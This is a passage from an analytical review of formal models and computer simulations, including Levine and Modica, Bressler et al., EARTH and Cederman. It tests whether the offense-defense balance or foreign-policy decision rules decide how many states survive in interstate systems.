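To keep this version simple, Levine and Modica assume that even a society with all but one unit of land is below the threshold. As long as both societies have land, they gain and lose it at the same rate, and the border moves at random until one of them has none left. The border then usually stays there for a long time, because the landless society can rely only on the outsiders' strength. Hegemony is common in this version because it is the only position that a state doesn't soon lose, not because large states beat small ones.

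Outsiders shorten these periods even though they are impartial, because adding the same amount to both sides of an unequal contest makes it less unequal. With $A_0 = 2$, a hegemon with 10 units of power has a strength of 12 against 2, or a ratio of 6. If the two societies are equally powerful per unit of land, the share of time that one of them rules everything is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon^{-\rho}}{2\varepsilon^{-\rho} + L - 1}$$

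where $\rho$ is the hegemon's ratio minus the threshold, or zero if the ratio is lower. (Their April 2013 draft has $L-2$ in place of $L-1$, apparently a miscount of the ways to divide the land.) The table uses ten units of land with one unit of power each, a threshold of 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Strength of outsiders | Hegemon's force ratio | Share of time under a hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | over 99.99% |
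| 1.5 | 7.7 | 99% |
| 2 | 6 | 69% |
| 2.25 | 5.4 | 38% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 18% |

In the last row, outsiders with a quarter of the insiders' combined power remove the tendency to hegemony. The land can be divided in eleven ways, all equally common, and two of them are hegemonies.

When outsiders are weak, a society with modestly more power per unit of land than its rival is the hegemon far more often. For example, if the outsiders' strength is 1.5 and the two societies have 1 and 0.8 units of power per unit of land, the stronger society is the hegemon 94% of the time and the weaker one 4%. In the October 2013 version, Levine and Modica add that a weak ability to collect taxes or to combine the power of different territories also favors diversity over hegemony. Both conditions resemble low returns to conquest.

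The threshold $\bar\phi$ acts as a kind of offense-defense balance, setting how much stronger than its challengers an owner must be to hold land securely. A higher threshold favors the attacker. With outsiders at 2, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 cuts the time under a hegemon from 69% to 18%, and lowering it to 4.5 raises that time to 88%. Easier attack leads to less consolidation, the opposite of what Gilpin expected, because a hegemon can only lose land through easier attacks, while their effects cancel out between two societies that both hold land. Levine and Modica emphasize the outsiders, but this effect follows from the same formula.

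### Outsiders in history

Levine and Modica support the theory with the share of time that regions spent under a single state. They count China as unified for 72% of the 2,234 years from 221 BCE, Egypt for 87% of the period from 2686 to 1069 BCE, and Persia for 84% of the period from 550 BCE to 651 CE. India and post-Roman Europe are the two large exceptions, and Levine and Modica attribute both to outsiders. Central Asians repeatedly invaded India, and the Vikings and then England interfered in continental Europe.

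The paper compares the outsiders' strength by population. England had about 8% of continental Europe's population and Scandinavia about 5%. Central Asia had about 5% of India's, and Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's. The pattern fits the model, but the comparison covers few regions, and population is a poor measure of military influence, since the Mongols conquered China in the thirteenth century despite their small numbers. They also set up their own hegemony, which can't happen in the simple model because its outsiders never take land.

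The explanation for Europe also combines a defensive advantage with a decision rule, which the hypothesis tries to separate. England could interfere because the sea protected it, and according to Levine and Modica, it consistently supported the weaker side. The outsiders in the formula follow no such policy. England's safety alone can't explain the result, because a strong island that always helped the stronger side might have hastened a European hegemony.

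### The cannon and the survival of inclusive states

Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, try to explain why Europe innovated more than India when both were divided among several states, a difference that outsiders had left unexplained. They distinguish *extractive* institutions, under which military elites have the upper hand, from *inclusive* ones, under which commercial elites do. They assume that extractive societies are more likely to win a direct confrontation.

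The model has only two units of land. Either each society holds one (a balance of power) or one society occupies both (a hegemony). In each period, one group may start a conflict. In a balance of power, a society's ruling elite may attack the other society, and under a hegemony, an occupied elite may rebel. The attackers and defenders then decide how much effort to put into the fight. Societies have an advantage when defending their own land. Outsiders make hegemonies less durable and a balance of power more durable.

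In the model, one of three situations can prevail over the long run: an extractive hegemony, a balance between extractive societies, or a balance between inclusive ones. The last requires strong outsiders and a military technology that makes defense demanding. A society can defend itself with little effort behind a secure wall, but it needs strong defensive forces once cannons can breach that wall. This need weakens, in the model, the military elite's incentive to establish an extractive society relative to the commercial elite's incentive to fight for an inclusive one.

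One might expect a weapon that breaches walls to lead to larger empires, and Levine and Modica credit it with the survival of competing inclusive states in Europe. But was it the cannon or the outsiders that kept several states alive? Their own cases allow a rough test:

| Region | Outsiders | Cannon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe after the cannon | Strong | Yes | Several states, relatively inclusive |
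| India before the British | Strong | Not in its modern form, according to Levine and Modica | Several states, extractive |
| China after the Mongols | Weak | Yes; it was invented there | Mostly one extractive state |

Europe and India differed in military technology, but both remained divided among several states. China and Europe both had cannons, but they faced different outsiders and had different numbers of states. By Levine and Modica's own count, Europe had been divided since the fall of Rome, long before it had cannons. This evidence suggests that outsiders explain why several states survived, while cannons explain what kind of states they were. Three regions are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways.

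Levine and Modica argue that without geographical barriers, military competition tends toward hegemony, contrary to the common view that it naturally produces a balance of power. Niou and Ordeshook's result seems to contradict this, but their states think ahead, while the groups in the 2022 model care only about the current period. The 2022 model also has no third society with land to lose that could rescue a victim, as South rescued East.

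Levine and Modica also describe a related model by Bilancini and colleagues, in which a balance of power can last only if the weaker groups are the ones likely to start conflicts. Which groups are likely to do so can depend on the military technology or the decision rule, so this result doesn't clearly favor either side of the hypothesis.

### When a larger offensive advantage improves welfare

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can limit their military competition, but only up to a "war constraint", beyond which one of them would prefer war. In this model, a state arms to deter its rival, but the expense makes peace less attractive to the state itself, so the rival has to arm more to deter it.

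Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended this model to study how offensive advantage affects states' welfare, rather than how many states survive. Their model has only two states, so no third state can come to the victim's aid. The loser of a war disappears, so every war leaves a single state.

In the simplest version, each state has one unit of resources per period, spends $a$ of it on arms, and receives half of some disputed issues worth $w$. The winner of a war gets all of the issues, keeps its own resources, gains a value of $\mu$ from ruling the loser's territory, and no longer needs arms. It also pays a war cost of $c$ in every period. If $\delta$ is the weight that states put on the next period relative to the current one, a state prefers peace to attacking a peaceful neighbor as long as its chance of winning is at most

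$$\frac{\delta(1-a) + w/2}{w - c + \delta(1+\mu)}$$

Let $\delta = 0.9$, $w = 0.4$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$. If both states spend 10% of their resources on arms, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above 61%. If they spend 40%, the threshold falls to 45%. Peace that requires heavy arms spending can therefore break down even when defenders have the advantage.

With the same numbers, a war can improve welfare. Each state gets 1.1 per period in a lightly armed peace and 0.8 in a heavily armed one. If the two heavily armed states fight, their average is about 0.89, even though the loser gets nothing afterwards, because the winner no longer needs an army. Bressler and colleagues find that welfare is U-shaped. It is highest under a strong defensive advantage, when deterrence takes few arms, and lowest in the middle, when states need large arsenals and wars are long. It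 recovers somewhat under a strong offensive advantage, because wars are then quick and take fewer arms. Their examples include the wars that unified China under the Qin and Japan around 1600. They add that consolidation through federation would be better still, since it avoids the war.

Moving from extreme defensive to extreme offensive advantage changes the model's only outcome from peace to war, which bears on how many states survive. This supports the strict form of the hypothesis, with some limits. If the war cost $c$ is high enough (above 0.74 in the example with light arms), even certain victory isn't worth a war, and the offense-defense balance becomes irrelevant.

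In some cases, the outcome also depends on what states expect each other to do. Suppose a lightly armed state has a 58% chance of winning if it attacks, 42% if it is attacked, and 50% if both sides attack at once. Neither state wants to attack a peaceful neighbor, because 58% is too low. But if each expects the other to attack, each does better by attacking too. The same conditions can lead to either lasting peace or a war that leaves only one state.

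Bressler and colleagues define the attacker as the side that strikes first, so their offensive advantage relates more to Jervis's question about striking first than to his question about the cost of taking and holding territory. They also include doctrine, nationalism and psychology in the offense-defense balance, which therefore covers more than the cost of weapons.

### What decides survival in each model

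| Model | What mainly decides who survives | Role of the offense-defense balance |
|---|---|---|
| Niou and Ordeshook | The distribution of resources, through the coalitions it makes possible | None; resources alone decide wars |
| Levine and Modica, 2013 | The strength of outsiders | An easier attack can break up a hegemony |
| Levine and Modica, 2022 | The strength of outsiders | Military technology affects which institutions survive |
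| Bressler and colleagues | The balance, unless war is too costly or expectations decide | Moves the system from peace to a war that leaves one state |

Wagner's model belongs with Niou and Ordeshook's. Alliances have no separate row because in those models they depend on the distribution of resources and the states' foresight.

The offense-defense balance has its clearest effect when two states face each other alone. When other states can intervene, survival depends largely on which states those are and what they would gain by intervening. This weakens the strict form of the hypothesis more than the looser one, because outsiders and allies also change how much a conqueror can expect to gain. But the models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether costs or decision rules matter more.

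## War costs against foreign-policy rules in the EARTH simulation

The political scientists Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll compared the effects of war costs and decision rules by varying both in a computer simulation called EARTH, short for "Exploring Alternative Realpolitik THeses". Realpolitik is foreign policy guided by power rather than principle. In *Exploring Realpolitik*, Stoll and Cusack (1990) argued that the key concepts of realpolitik were vague and that simulations could help researchers work out what those concepts imply for a system of many states. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka had already simulated politics on a map of hexagons in 1977.

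Cusack and Stoll's 1994 article *Collective Security and State Survival in the Interstate System* tested war costs against foreign-policy rules in 3,240 runs of EARTH, each lasting up to 1,000 turns. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* later listed earlier models of large polities, including Bremer and Mihalka's model and the 1990 book, and criticized most of them for relying on a small number of runs, but this criticism hardly applies to the 1994 article.

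### How a run works

Each run starts with 98 hexagonal states, and every state follows one of four decision rules. Under one rule, collective security, a state never attacks and always helps victims who ask. Cusack and Stoll varied the number of states with this rule from 0 to 88.

A state considering an attack must estimate the other side's strength, and it can be wrong. If it attacks, the victim can ask other states for help. Every participant in a war loses a share of its power, called the war cost. The losers also give up territory and pay reparations to the winners. States grow at different rates, so the distribution of power can change without a war. Only one war can take place at a time.

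Just over 40% of the runs, or about 1,300, stayed plural for all 1,000 turns, and the rest ended in hegemony. Some of the plural systems could still have become hegemonies in a longer run. If the risk of hegemony were the same in every turn, 40% of systems would stay plural for 1,000 turns and 16% for 2,000.

### Why the coefficients can't be compared directly

Cusack and Stoll used a probit model to estimate how each input affected the chance that a run stayed plural. A probit model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results to get an index $z$. The probability is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An index of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 84%, and −1 gives 16%.

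| Input | What a higher value means | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| War cost | Each participant loses more of its power | 5.29 |
| Collective-security states | More states follow this rule | 0.01 |
| Estimation error | States misjudge each other's power more | −0.04 |
| Reparations | Losers pay more to winners | −2.67 |
| Growth variation | Growth rates differ more | −1.15 |

As expected, costly wars and collective security help a system keep multiple states, while large reparations help winners grow. Errors and unequal growth make multiple states less likely to survive, as they did when added to the example based on Niou and Ordeshook's theory.

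The sizes of the coefficients are misleading because each shows the effect of one unit, and the units differ. War cost is a share, so one unit is the difference between losing nothing and losing everything. One unit of collective security is a single state out of 98. If war cost were expressed in percentage points, its coefficient would be about 0.05. If collective security were expressed as a share of all states, its coefficient would be about 1. Either change alone would reduce the ratio between the two coefficients from 529:1 to about 5:1 without changing the simulation.

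### The comparison over the tested ranges

It is fairer to compare the inputs by moving each one across the range that Cusack and Stoll tested. They report a predicted probability of 39.8% at middle values, which corresponds to an index of about −0.26. The other probabilities here are calculated from that figure and the coefficients, starting from a middle war cost of 10% and no collective-security states.

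Reducing the war cost from 10% to 5% lowers the index by $0.05 \times 5.29 = 0.26$ and the probability to 30%. Increasing it from 10% to 20% raises the index by 0.53 and the probability to 61%. Across the tested range of 5% to 20%, war cost shifts the index by 0.79 and the probability by 31 percentage points.

Rounding makes the comparison for collective security imprecise. The comparison multiplies a published coefficient of 0.01 by 88, and the unrounded coefficient could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015.

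| Change | Shift in the index | Chance of a plural system |
|---|---|---|
| War cost from 5% to 20% | 0.79 | From 30% to 61% |
| 0 to 88 collective-security states, coefficient 0.005 | 0.44 | From 40% to 57% |
| The same, coefficient 0.008 | 0.70 | From 40% to 67% |
| The same, coefficient 0.010 | 0.88 | From 40% to 73% |
| The same, coefficient 0.015 | 1.32 | From 40% to 86% |

War cost and the decision rule have equal effects on the index if the true coefficient is about 0.009. A higher coefficient would make the rule's effect larger than that of war cost, and a lower one would make it smaller. The published figure is too coarse to show which effect is larger, but it rules out war cost having a much larger effect than the decision rule.

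The gains in probability also depend on its starting value. With a coefficient of 0.01, adding 88 collective-security states raises the chance of a plural system by 34 percentage points if the war cost is 5%, but by only 27 if it is 20%, because the chance starts higher at 20%. The shift in the index is therefore the better measure for comparing the two inputs.

### Longer-lived systems and longer-lived states

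Cusack and Stoll also modeled how many turns a system lasted and how many turns individual states survived. The same calculation over the tested ranges gives these effects:

| Outcome | War cost from 5% to 20% | 0 to 88 collective-security states |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the plural system | About 357 turns longer | About 384 turns longer |
| Survival of an individual state | About 79 turns longer | About 596 turns longer |

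War costs and decision rules again have similar effects on how long the system lasts. Each percentage point of war cost adds about 24 turns, and each collective-security state adds a little more than 4. For individual states, however, the decision rule matters more than seven times as much as war costs.

A system can remain plural even if most of its states disappear. Suppose that in one 1,000-turn run, 94 states disappear after an average of 100 turns and the other four survive to the end. In another, 10 states disappear after an average of 100 turns and 88 survive. Both systems are still plural at the end, but the average state survives 137 turns in the first and 908 in the second.

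War cost may do little for individual states because it doesn't help the first victim. If a state with 30 units of power attacks one with 10 and each loses a fifth, they have 24 and 8, so the attacker is still three times as strong. Its losses weaken it against states that stayed out of the war, so war cost protects later victims more than the first. Collective security can protect the first victim as well. If three other states with 10 units each come to its aid, the attacker faces 40 units and loses.

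Across the tested ranges, decision rules matter about as much as war cost for whether a system stays plural, and much more for how long its states survive. This is evidence against even the looser form of the hypothesis.

### What 88 collective-security states change

If every state follows collective security, no war occurs, but only because the rule forbids attacks. We therefore can't infer from this result whether a promise to help victims deters attackers.

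The same problem affects the comparison to a lesser degree. Going from 0 to 88 collective-security states adds 88 potential helpers, but it also cuts the number of potential attackers from 98 to 10. If every state were equally likely to get the chance to attack, having fewer attackers could by itself eliminate about nine tenths of the attacks. To separate the two effects, a researcher could run EARTH with 88 states that never attack or help anyone, and compare the results.

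Even 88 collective-security states often fail to prevent hegemony. With a coefficient of 0.01, the model still predicts hegemony in about 27% of runs at middle values. This may be because collective security rules out preventive war. A state that grows faster than the others can become too strong to stop before it attacks anyone, and the collective-security states can't act until it does.

The figure of 88 out of 98 states may be too high, because many states may promise collective security without practicing it. The members of the League of Nations had committed to protecting each other from aggression, but they didn't stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. If no more than 20 of the 98 states follow the rule, it raises the chance of a plural system only from 40% to 48%, again with a coefficient of 0.01. Increasing the war cost from 10% to about 14% would have the same effect.

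The range for war cost is just as debatable. If real wars cost only between 5% and 10%, war cost shifts the index by 0.26, about as much as 26 collective-security states do. EARTH can't show which ranges are realistic.

### What EARTH leaves out

The war cost in EARTH applies to both attackers and defenders, so the comparison is relevant only to the looser form of the hypothesis. One way to test the strict form would be to set different costs for the two sides, for example 20% for the attacker and 5% for the defender, and then reverse them.

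Even for the looser form, war cost is only part of the cost side. Reparations are a kind of return to conquest, since they determine how much a winner gains from the losers. If reparations and war cost are on the same scale, one percentage point of war cost offsets about two points of reparations. If war cost rose from 5% to 20% while reparations fell by 10 percentage points, the index would shift by 1.06, compared with 0.88 for collective security at a coefficient of 0.01. Costs as a group might therefore matter more than collective security, even though war cost alone doesn't clearly do so. But the number of collective-security states captures only one of the differences among EARTH's four rules.

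Allowing only one war at a time may also favor collective security. Suppose two victims have 10 units of power each, six helpers have 10 each, and two attackers have 45 each. If the attackers strike one after the other, each faces 70 units and loses. If they strike at the same time and the helpers divide evenly, each attacker faces only 40 and wins. But simultaneous wars can hurt an expanding state, since another state may attack it while its forces are fighting elsewhere. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

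Gavan Duffy had tested this assumption in *Concurrent Interstate Conflict Simulations* (1992), which replicated Cusack and Stoll's earlier work but allowed several wars at once. His results cast doubt on some of their findings. The replication predates the 1994 article, so it doesn't directly show whether the estimates for war cost and collective security would hold if wars could overlap, but it is a reason not to put much weight on small differences between them.

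The 1994 runs also left out civil wars. *Civil Reality* (Stoll, 2005) added them to a simulated realist world. *Civil Engineering* (Stoll, 2011) reports later experiments with EARTH, in which features of this world were not the dominant causes of civil war, but losing territory in an interstate war affected a state's chances of having one. If defeat makes civil war more likely, the loser alone bears that part of the war's cost. This would increase the winner's lead, unlike the war cost that Cusack and Stoll varied in 1994.

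## The attack threshold in Cederman's simulations of conquest

EARTH can't show what happens when attack gets easier relative to defense, because it applies the same war cost to both sides. Simulations by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman come closer. In his 2001 draft, one threshold sets how far a state must outnumber a neighbor at their shared border before it is likely to attack, and likely to win if it does. In one run, Cederman lowered this threshold by 10% after 66 states had formed, and only six were left at the end.

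Cederman was trying to explain why the sizes of wars follow a power law. In his data for 1820 to 1997, each tenfold increase in size makes a war about 2.6 times less likely. He therefore reports the sizes of his simulated wars in detail but gives the number of surviving states only for individual sample runs.

### How a war on one border weakens the others

The draft simulates a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each of which starts as an independent unit. Cederman gives 45 randomly chosen units a stock of resources and the others nothing, so that some would-be conquerors have a head start. At least 21 of the 66 states left at period 500 had capitals that began with nothing, so the head start didn't determine which states survived.

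A state spreads 15% of its forces evenly across its borders and moves the other 85% to wherever it needs them. Suppose South has 100 units and five neighbors. It keeps 3 units on each border, so a single attacker would face those 3 plus all 85 mobile units, or 88. Now West attacks with 100. South has to divide its mobile forces between West and any new attacker in proportion to their strength. If East also attacked with 100, it would face only 3 + 42.5 = 45.5. West's attack has raised East's superiority over South from 1.14 to 2.2, although East hasn't gained anything and South hasn't yet lost any territory.

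At a threshold of 2.2, East has an even chance of attacking if it considers South in that period. Wars can therefore spread in this model without alliances and start a chain of conquests.

### From 66 states to six

Cederman needed many states for his experiment, so he tuned the model until the first 500 periods produced them. The survival of 66 states is therefore not evidence that such systems tend to remain divided among many states.

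Distance may explain why there were about 66 states. On a grid of 900 squares, that is an average of 13.6 squares per state. A state made up of every square within two steps of its capital has 13, and provinces that close pay nearly all of their taxes. The match could be a coincidence, but Cederman says the loss of revenue with distance was very important in slowing conquest. He kept the capitals' reach short to get a reasonably stable system.

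From period 500, each state has a 0.1% chance per period of adopting an offensive technology, which lowers its attack threshold from 2.2 to 1.98. By period 760, about 23% of states should have adopted it on average, but no state had conquered anything. Fighting broke out in period 770. By period 809, it had wiped out a state that lacked the technology and was surrounded by states that had it, as well as one of those neighbors. Some larger states without the technology also joined in and gained territory.

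At period 10,000, all six remaining states had the technology. They held an average of 150 squares each, and most of these squares were too far from a capital for the state to collect more than about a fifth of their taxes.

### What the 10% cut changes

The probability that a state attacks, or that it wins in a given period of fighting, is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (r/t)^{-c}}$$

where $r$ is the ratio of its forces to its opponent's at the border, $t$ is the threshold and $c$ sets how steeply the probability rises around it. (The draft leaves out the minus sign, which would make the weakest states the most aggressive. Cederman's later manuscript includes it.) For the decision to attack, $c$ is 50, so the probability rises almost like a step. For victory, $c$ is only 10.

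| Force ratio | Chance of attack: old → new threshold | Chance of victory per period: old → new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.004% → 0.8% | 12% → 28% |
| 2.0 | 0.8% → 62% | 28% → 53% |
| 2.1 | 9% → 95% | 39% → 64% |
| 2.2 | 50% → 99.5% | 50% → 74% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% → nearly 100% | 78% → 91% |

The cut makes states both more willing to attack and better at fighting. Cederman always changes the two together, but the formula lets us calculate what each would do alone. If a period of fighting ends without a victory, the battle stops with a probability of 20% and otherwise continues. An attacker with a 39% chance per period therefore wins the battle in the end about 76% of the time, and one with a 64% chance wins about 90% of the time. (The defender's own chance of winning is negligible at these ratios.) For a state that outnumbers its neighbor by 2.1 to 1 and is deciding whether to attack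 it, this gives:

| What the technology changes | Chance that the state attacks | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance that it attacks and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 76% | 7% |
| Combat only | 9% | 90% | 8% |
| Willingness only | 95% | 76% | 72% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 85% |

Nearly all of the increase in conquest comes from states' greater willingness to attack, and better weapons alone would add little. Because battles destroy no forces, a state can try again after a failed attack, so each attempt's chance of success matters even less.

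These figures apply to one decision at a fixed force ratio, and we can't infer from them how many states would survive if only one threshold changed. But they make it hard to explain the fall from 66 states to six by weapons alone, so the run is weak evidence that the offense-defense balance matters more than the decision rule.

### Would the 66 states have survived without the cut?

To attribute the fall to the technology, we'd want to know what happens to the same 66 states if the threshold stays at 2.2 until period 10,000. The draft's main text doesn't report such a run. Cederman knew he needed a stable starting point to separate the technology's effect from background noise, and the lack of conquests between periods 500 and 760 suggests he had one. However, 260 periods is short compared with the second stage's 9,500.

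The length of the run matters because the threshold is probabilistic. In each period, a peaceful state picks one neighbor at random and decides whether to attack it. Suppose the state has five neighbors and its superiority over one of them never changes. If this superiority is about 2.0, the state has an even chance of attacking that neighbor at least once in 500 periods. Over 9,500 periods, a superiority of about 1.9 gives the same chance. Some borders that held through the first stage could therefore fail later without any new technology, and each conquest could set off others.

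Cederman varied the size of the cut, running the second stage 30 times each with cuts of 5%, 10% and 15%. With the smallest cut, a war ten times as large was about 5.6 times less likely. With the largest, it was only about 2.6 times less likely, so large wars were more common. This is good evidence that the cut affected how far wars spread, but weaker evidence about consolidation, because he doesn't report how many states survived and all 90 runs began with the same map of 66 states.

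The cut in the threshold is also permanent, and states have no way to counter it. Cederman points out that real defenders would probably respond to an offensive innovation with defensive technologies, which would raise the threshold again. Whether six states would still remain at the end then depends on how many conquests happen before that response. In the sample run, the first conquests came 270 periods after the technology appeared, so defenders would have had that long to respond before any took place.

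Cederman also tried strictly defensive mechanisms, which he discusses as a possible way to add alliances. They calmed the system but prevented the large wars he was trying to reproduce, so he left them out. If fewer large wars mean fewer conquests, these trials suggest that a defensive decision rule can slow consolidation without a change in the attack threshold. The trials were preliminary, and he doesn't report how many states survived.

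### Why a strong defense can also leave fewer states

Cederman reports that fewer states were left when the attack threshold was too high from the start, which he attributes to reduced competition. One might expect the opposite if easier attacks leave fewer states. He doesn't give figures or say how high was too high, but he found power laws, which require a substantial number of states, at thresholds of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0.

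A likely explanation is that growing states block each other from conquering the whole system. When attack is fairly easy, many states grow at the same time, and each soon runs into others that have grown too. Under a threshold of 2.2, a state with 40 units can attack a neighbor with 10 but not one with 30. When attack is hard, most states never grow. If one state gets lucky and becomes large enough to pass the threshold, it meets only small neighbors, and each conquest increases its lead over the remaining ones.

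The outcome then depends on how often conquerors emerge compared with how long one takes to overrun the map. Suppose that conquerors emerge independently of each other, and that a lucky state needs 200 periods to overrun the map if no rival grows in the meantime. If a new conqueror emerges somewhere every 20 periods on average, the lucky state will almost certainly meet rivals. If one emerges every 2,000 periods on average, the lucky state has about a 90% chance of meeting none. If the threshold is so high that no state can ever grow, all of them survive.

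The number of surviving states could therefore rise as defense gets stronger, then fall, and finally jump to the original number. A shorter run could hide the fall because it might end before the first conqueror appears. The limits distance puts on taxes could also stop a lone conqueror before it takes everything, although in the draft even the most remote province adds a fifth of a full province's revenue.

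This effect is consistent with the hypothesis that the offense-defense balance determines how a system ends up, but to predict the outcome we also have to know whether the states have already grown. Raising the threshold in a world with several large powers could preserve them, while the same threshold in a world of small states could allow an empire to form. The order of events also matters when the threshold is lowered. Cederman lowered it only after the states had grown, so his sample run doesn't show how a world with a threshold of 1.98 from the beginning would have developed.

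### Technology as reach

The published version, *Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman 2003), changes what technology does. It fixes the threshold for both attack and victory at 3, following the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. Technology instead increases the distance over which states can collect taxes and use their forces. This follows another of Gilpin's arguments, that better transportation lets a state exercise power over a larger area.

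The 2003 version also changed combat. A defender outnumbered two to one almost certainly wins, whereas in the draft it could hold out but had practically no chance of winning a battle outright. Battles also now cause losses, with each side destroying a tenth of the forces it faces.

At a distance of $d$ squares from its capital, a state can use the fraction

$$f(d) = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + (d/D)^3}$$

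of a province's taxes, and the same fraction of the forces it sends there. (Cederman's manuscript, *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles*, prints the exponent as −3, but then the most distant provinces would be the most valuable, contrary to his description.) The reach $D$ starts at 2 squares and grows to 22 for a state that keeps up with the latest technology. At a distance of 10 squares, the usable fraction rises from 11% to 92%.

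The longer reach affects attack and defense differently depending on which side is far from home. The next table shows how large a force the attacker must send to the border, as a multiple of the defender's forces, to have an even chance of victory when both sides have the same technology.

| Situation | Reach of 2 squares | Reach of 22 squares |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker fights 10 squares from its capital, the defender 3 squares from its own | 8.6 | 3.2 |
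| The attacker fights 3 squares from its capital, the defender 10 squares from its own | 1.05 | 2.8 |

When distance decay weakens, a large state can attack distant neighbors more easily, and those neighbors have more difficulty taking its outer provinces. At first, a small state near an empire's edge needs forces only slightly larger than the empire's to take a province there. Later it needs almost three times the empire's forces. Weaker distance decay therefore favors whichever side fights farther from home, usually the larger state, rather than attackers in general. It also increases the returns to conquest.

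Cederman's 2003 sample run starts with 200 states on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. After 500 periods without technological change there are 205, because some states have collapsed into several smaller ones. States' reach then grows for 10,000 periods, and 35 states are left at the end. Small states survive partly because they have fewer borders to defend, and the edge of the grid shields some of them, much as a coast or a mountain range might.

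This is better evidence for the looser form of the hypothesis than the draft's sample run, because the states always look for an effective superiority of about three to one before attacking, and only the effect of distance on their strength changes. But the 200 states start with an average of 12.5 squares each, so a lone conqueror can't emerge among tiny neighbors as it might in the draft. This is also again a single run, which Cederman chose because it was typical in how well its wars fit a power law, not in how many states survived.

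### Technology and the alert rule compared

For the 2003 version, Cederman did run the simulation 15 times without technological change. In another 15 runs, he removed the alert rule. Normally, a peaceful state considers an unprovoked attack in only 1% of periods. Under the alert rule, if it or one of its neighbors starts fighting, it considers an attack in every period until things have calmed down. The table gives the medians for these and other settings, with the range of war sizes converted from powers of ten.

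| Setting | Number of wars | Size of the largest war relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the reach grows by 20 squares, the threshold is 3 | 204 | About 16,000 |
| The reach grows by 10 squares | 267 | About 5,000 |
| The reach doesn't grow | 132 | About 25 |
| No alert rule | 696 | About 40 |
| The reach grows by 10 squares, the threshold is 2.5 | 210 | About 20,000 |

Without technological change, wars still happen, but they stay small. Without the alert rule, there are more than three times as many wars as in the standard setting, but they also stay small. Large wars in this model therefore require both technology that makes new conquests possible and states that react to fighting nearby.

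Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 makes up for halving the growth in reach. Cederman had to combine the two changes because, with the full growth in reach, the lower threshold would have merged all the fighting into one conflict. He describes this as a test of the attack threshold, but the manuscript's list of settings also gives 2.5 as an alternative for the victory threshold. He seems to have changed both thresholds together again, so this comparison, like the draft, can't separate the effect of weapons from the effect of willingness to attack.

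How far a state could reach mattered much more than exactly how its power declined with distance. The range of war sizes hardly changed when the fraction of power that remains usable at long distances rose from 10% to 20%, or when the distance function became steeper.

These results all concern the sizes of wars. Large wars probably eliminate more states than small ones, but a long war between two well-matched powers can be large and eliminate neither. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to count the surviving states in runs like these and vary the attack threshold, the victory threshold and the alert rule separately. The choice of ranges would also matter, since removing the alert rule completely and increasing reach elevenfold are both big changes.

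### Empires that rule through intermediaries

In these simulations, every capital rules its provinces directly, so distance limits how much it gains from each conquest. Medieval empires got around this limit by letting local rulers collect taxes and pass part of them on. *Growing Sovereignty* (Cederman and Girardin 2005) models this alternative, starting with provinces in a line on either side of a capital.

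Suppose each province produces one unit, every ruler collects 80% from those directly below him, and nobody can collect anything from more than three squares away. Under direct rule, a capital with ten provinces on one side gets 0.8 from each of the nearest three, or 2.4 in total, and nothing from the other seven. Under indirect rule, each province pays the next one closer to the capital, which passes on 80% of everything it has. The capital then receives

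$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^{10} \approx 3.6$$

Direct rule brings in more with up to four provinces on each side, and indirect rule brings in more with five or more. If technology increases the reach to six squares, direct rule yields 4.8 and is better at any length.

Even a sharp limit on a capital's reach doesn't have to limit the size of an empire, as long as intermediaries are willing to pass taxes on. Each additional province adds less, with the tenth adding only about 0.11. Still, a model that allows only direct rule will exaggerate how strongly distance protects a plural system. This result depends on how power declines with distance. Cederman and Girardin prove that if power declines by the same percentage with each square, direct rule is always more efficient, so intermediaries don't help a capital overcome distance.

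They then built a simulation with 200 states on a 30 by 30 grid, in which states can have any number of levels. A state takes over a neighbor whole once its advantage is large enough, apparently 2.5 to 1. These conquests always succeed and use up no resources. A capital can also bypass an intermediary and rule the intermediary's provinces directly if it is strong enough and would gain from doing so.

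The distance at which a capital can still collect half of the normal tax grows from 3 squares to 10 over 1,000 periods. Four centers of conquest had already subdued the areas around them by period 136, when this distance would still be under 4 squares if it grows evenly. With a short reach, Cederman's 2003 model still had 205 states after 500 periods. Intermediaries may explain part of this difference, but so may the lower threshold, the certainty of victory, and the rule that one conquest takes a whole state instead of one province.

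## Simulations and statistics drawn from history

Cederman's simulations use invented maps, so they can show how conquest might work but not whether it worked that way anywhere. Other researchers have put real terrain, estimated harvests and archaeological findings into similar simulations. Political scientists have also looked for the effects of the offense-defense balance in past wars, though they disagree about how to measure the balance.

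### Why early polities grew and collapsed

In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin varied six inputs in every possible combination, 486 in all. Each simulation lasted 1,000 years. They took several of the ranges from archaeology and history. Chiefs, for example, hold power for an average of 5, 10 or 20 years, because few early rulers lasted longer than 20 or 30. An analysis of variance, which divides the differences between runs among the inputs that produced them, gave these shares:

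| Input | Values | Share of variation in the size of the largest polity | Share of variation in the lifetime of large polities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 1, 2 | 39.8% | 19.9% |
| Chief's average time in power | 5, 10, 20 years | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| Villages on the map | 37, 61, 91 | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| Tribute paid to the level above | 10%, 20%, 30% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Variation in villages' productivity | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
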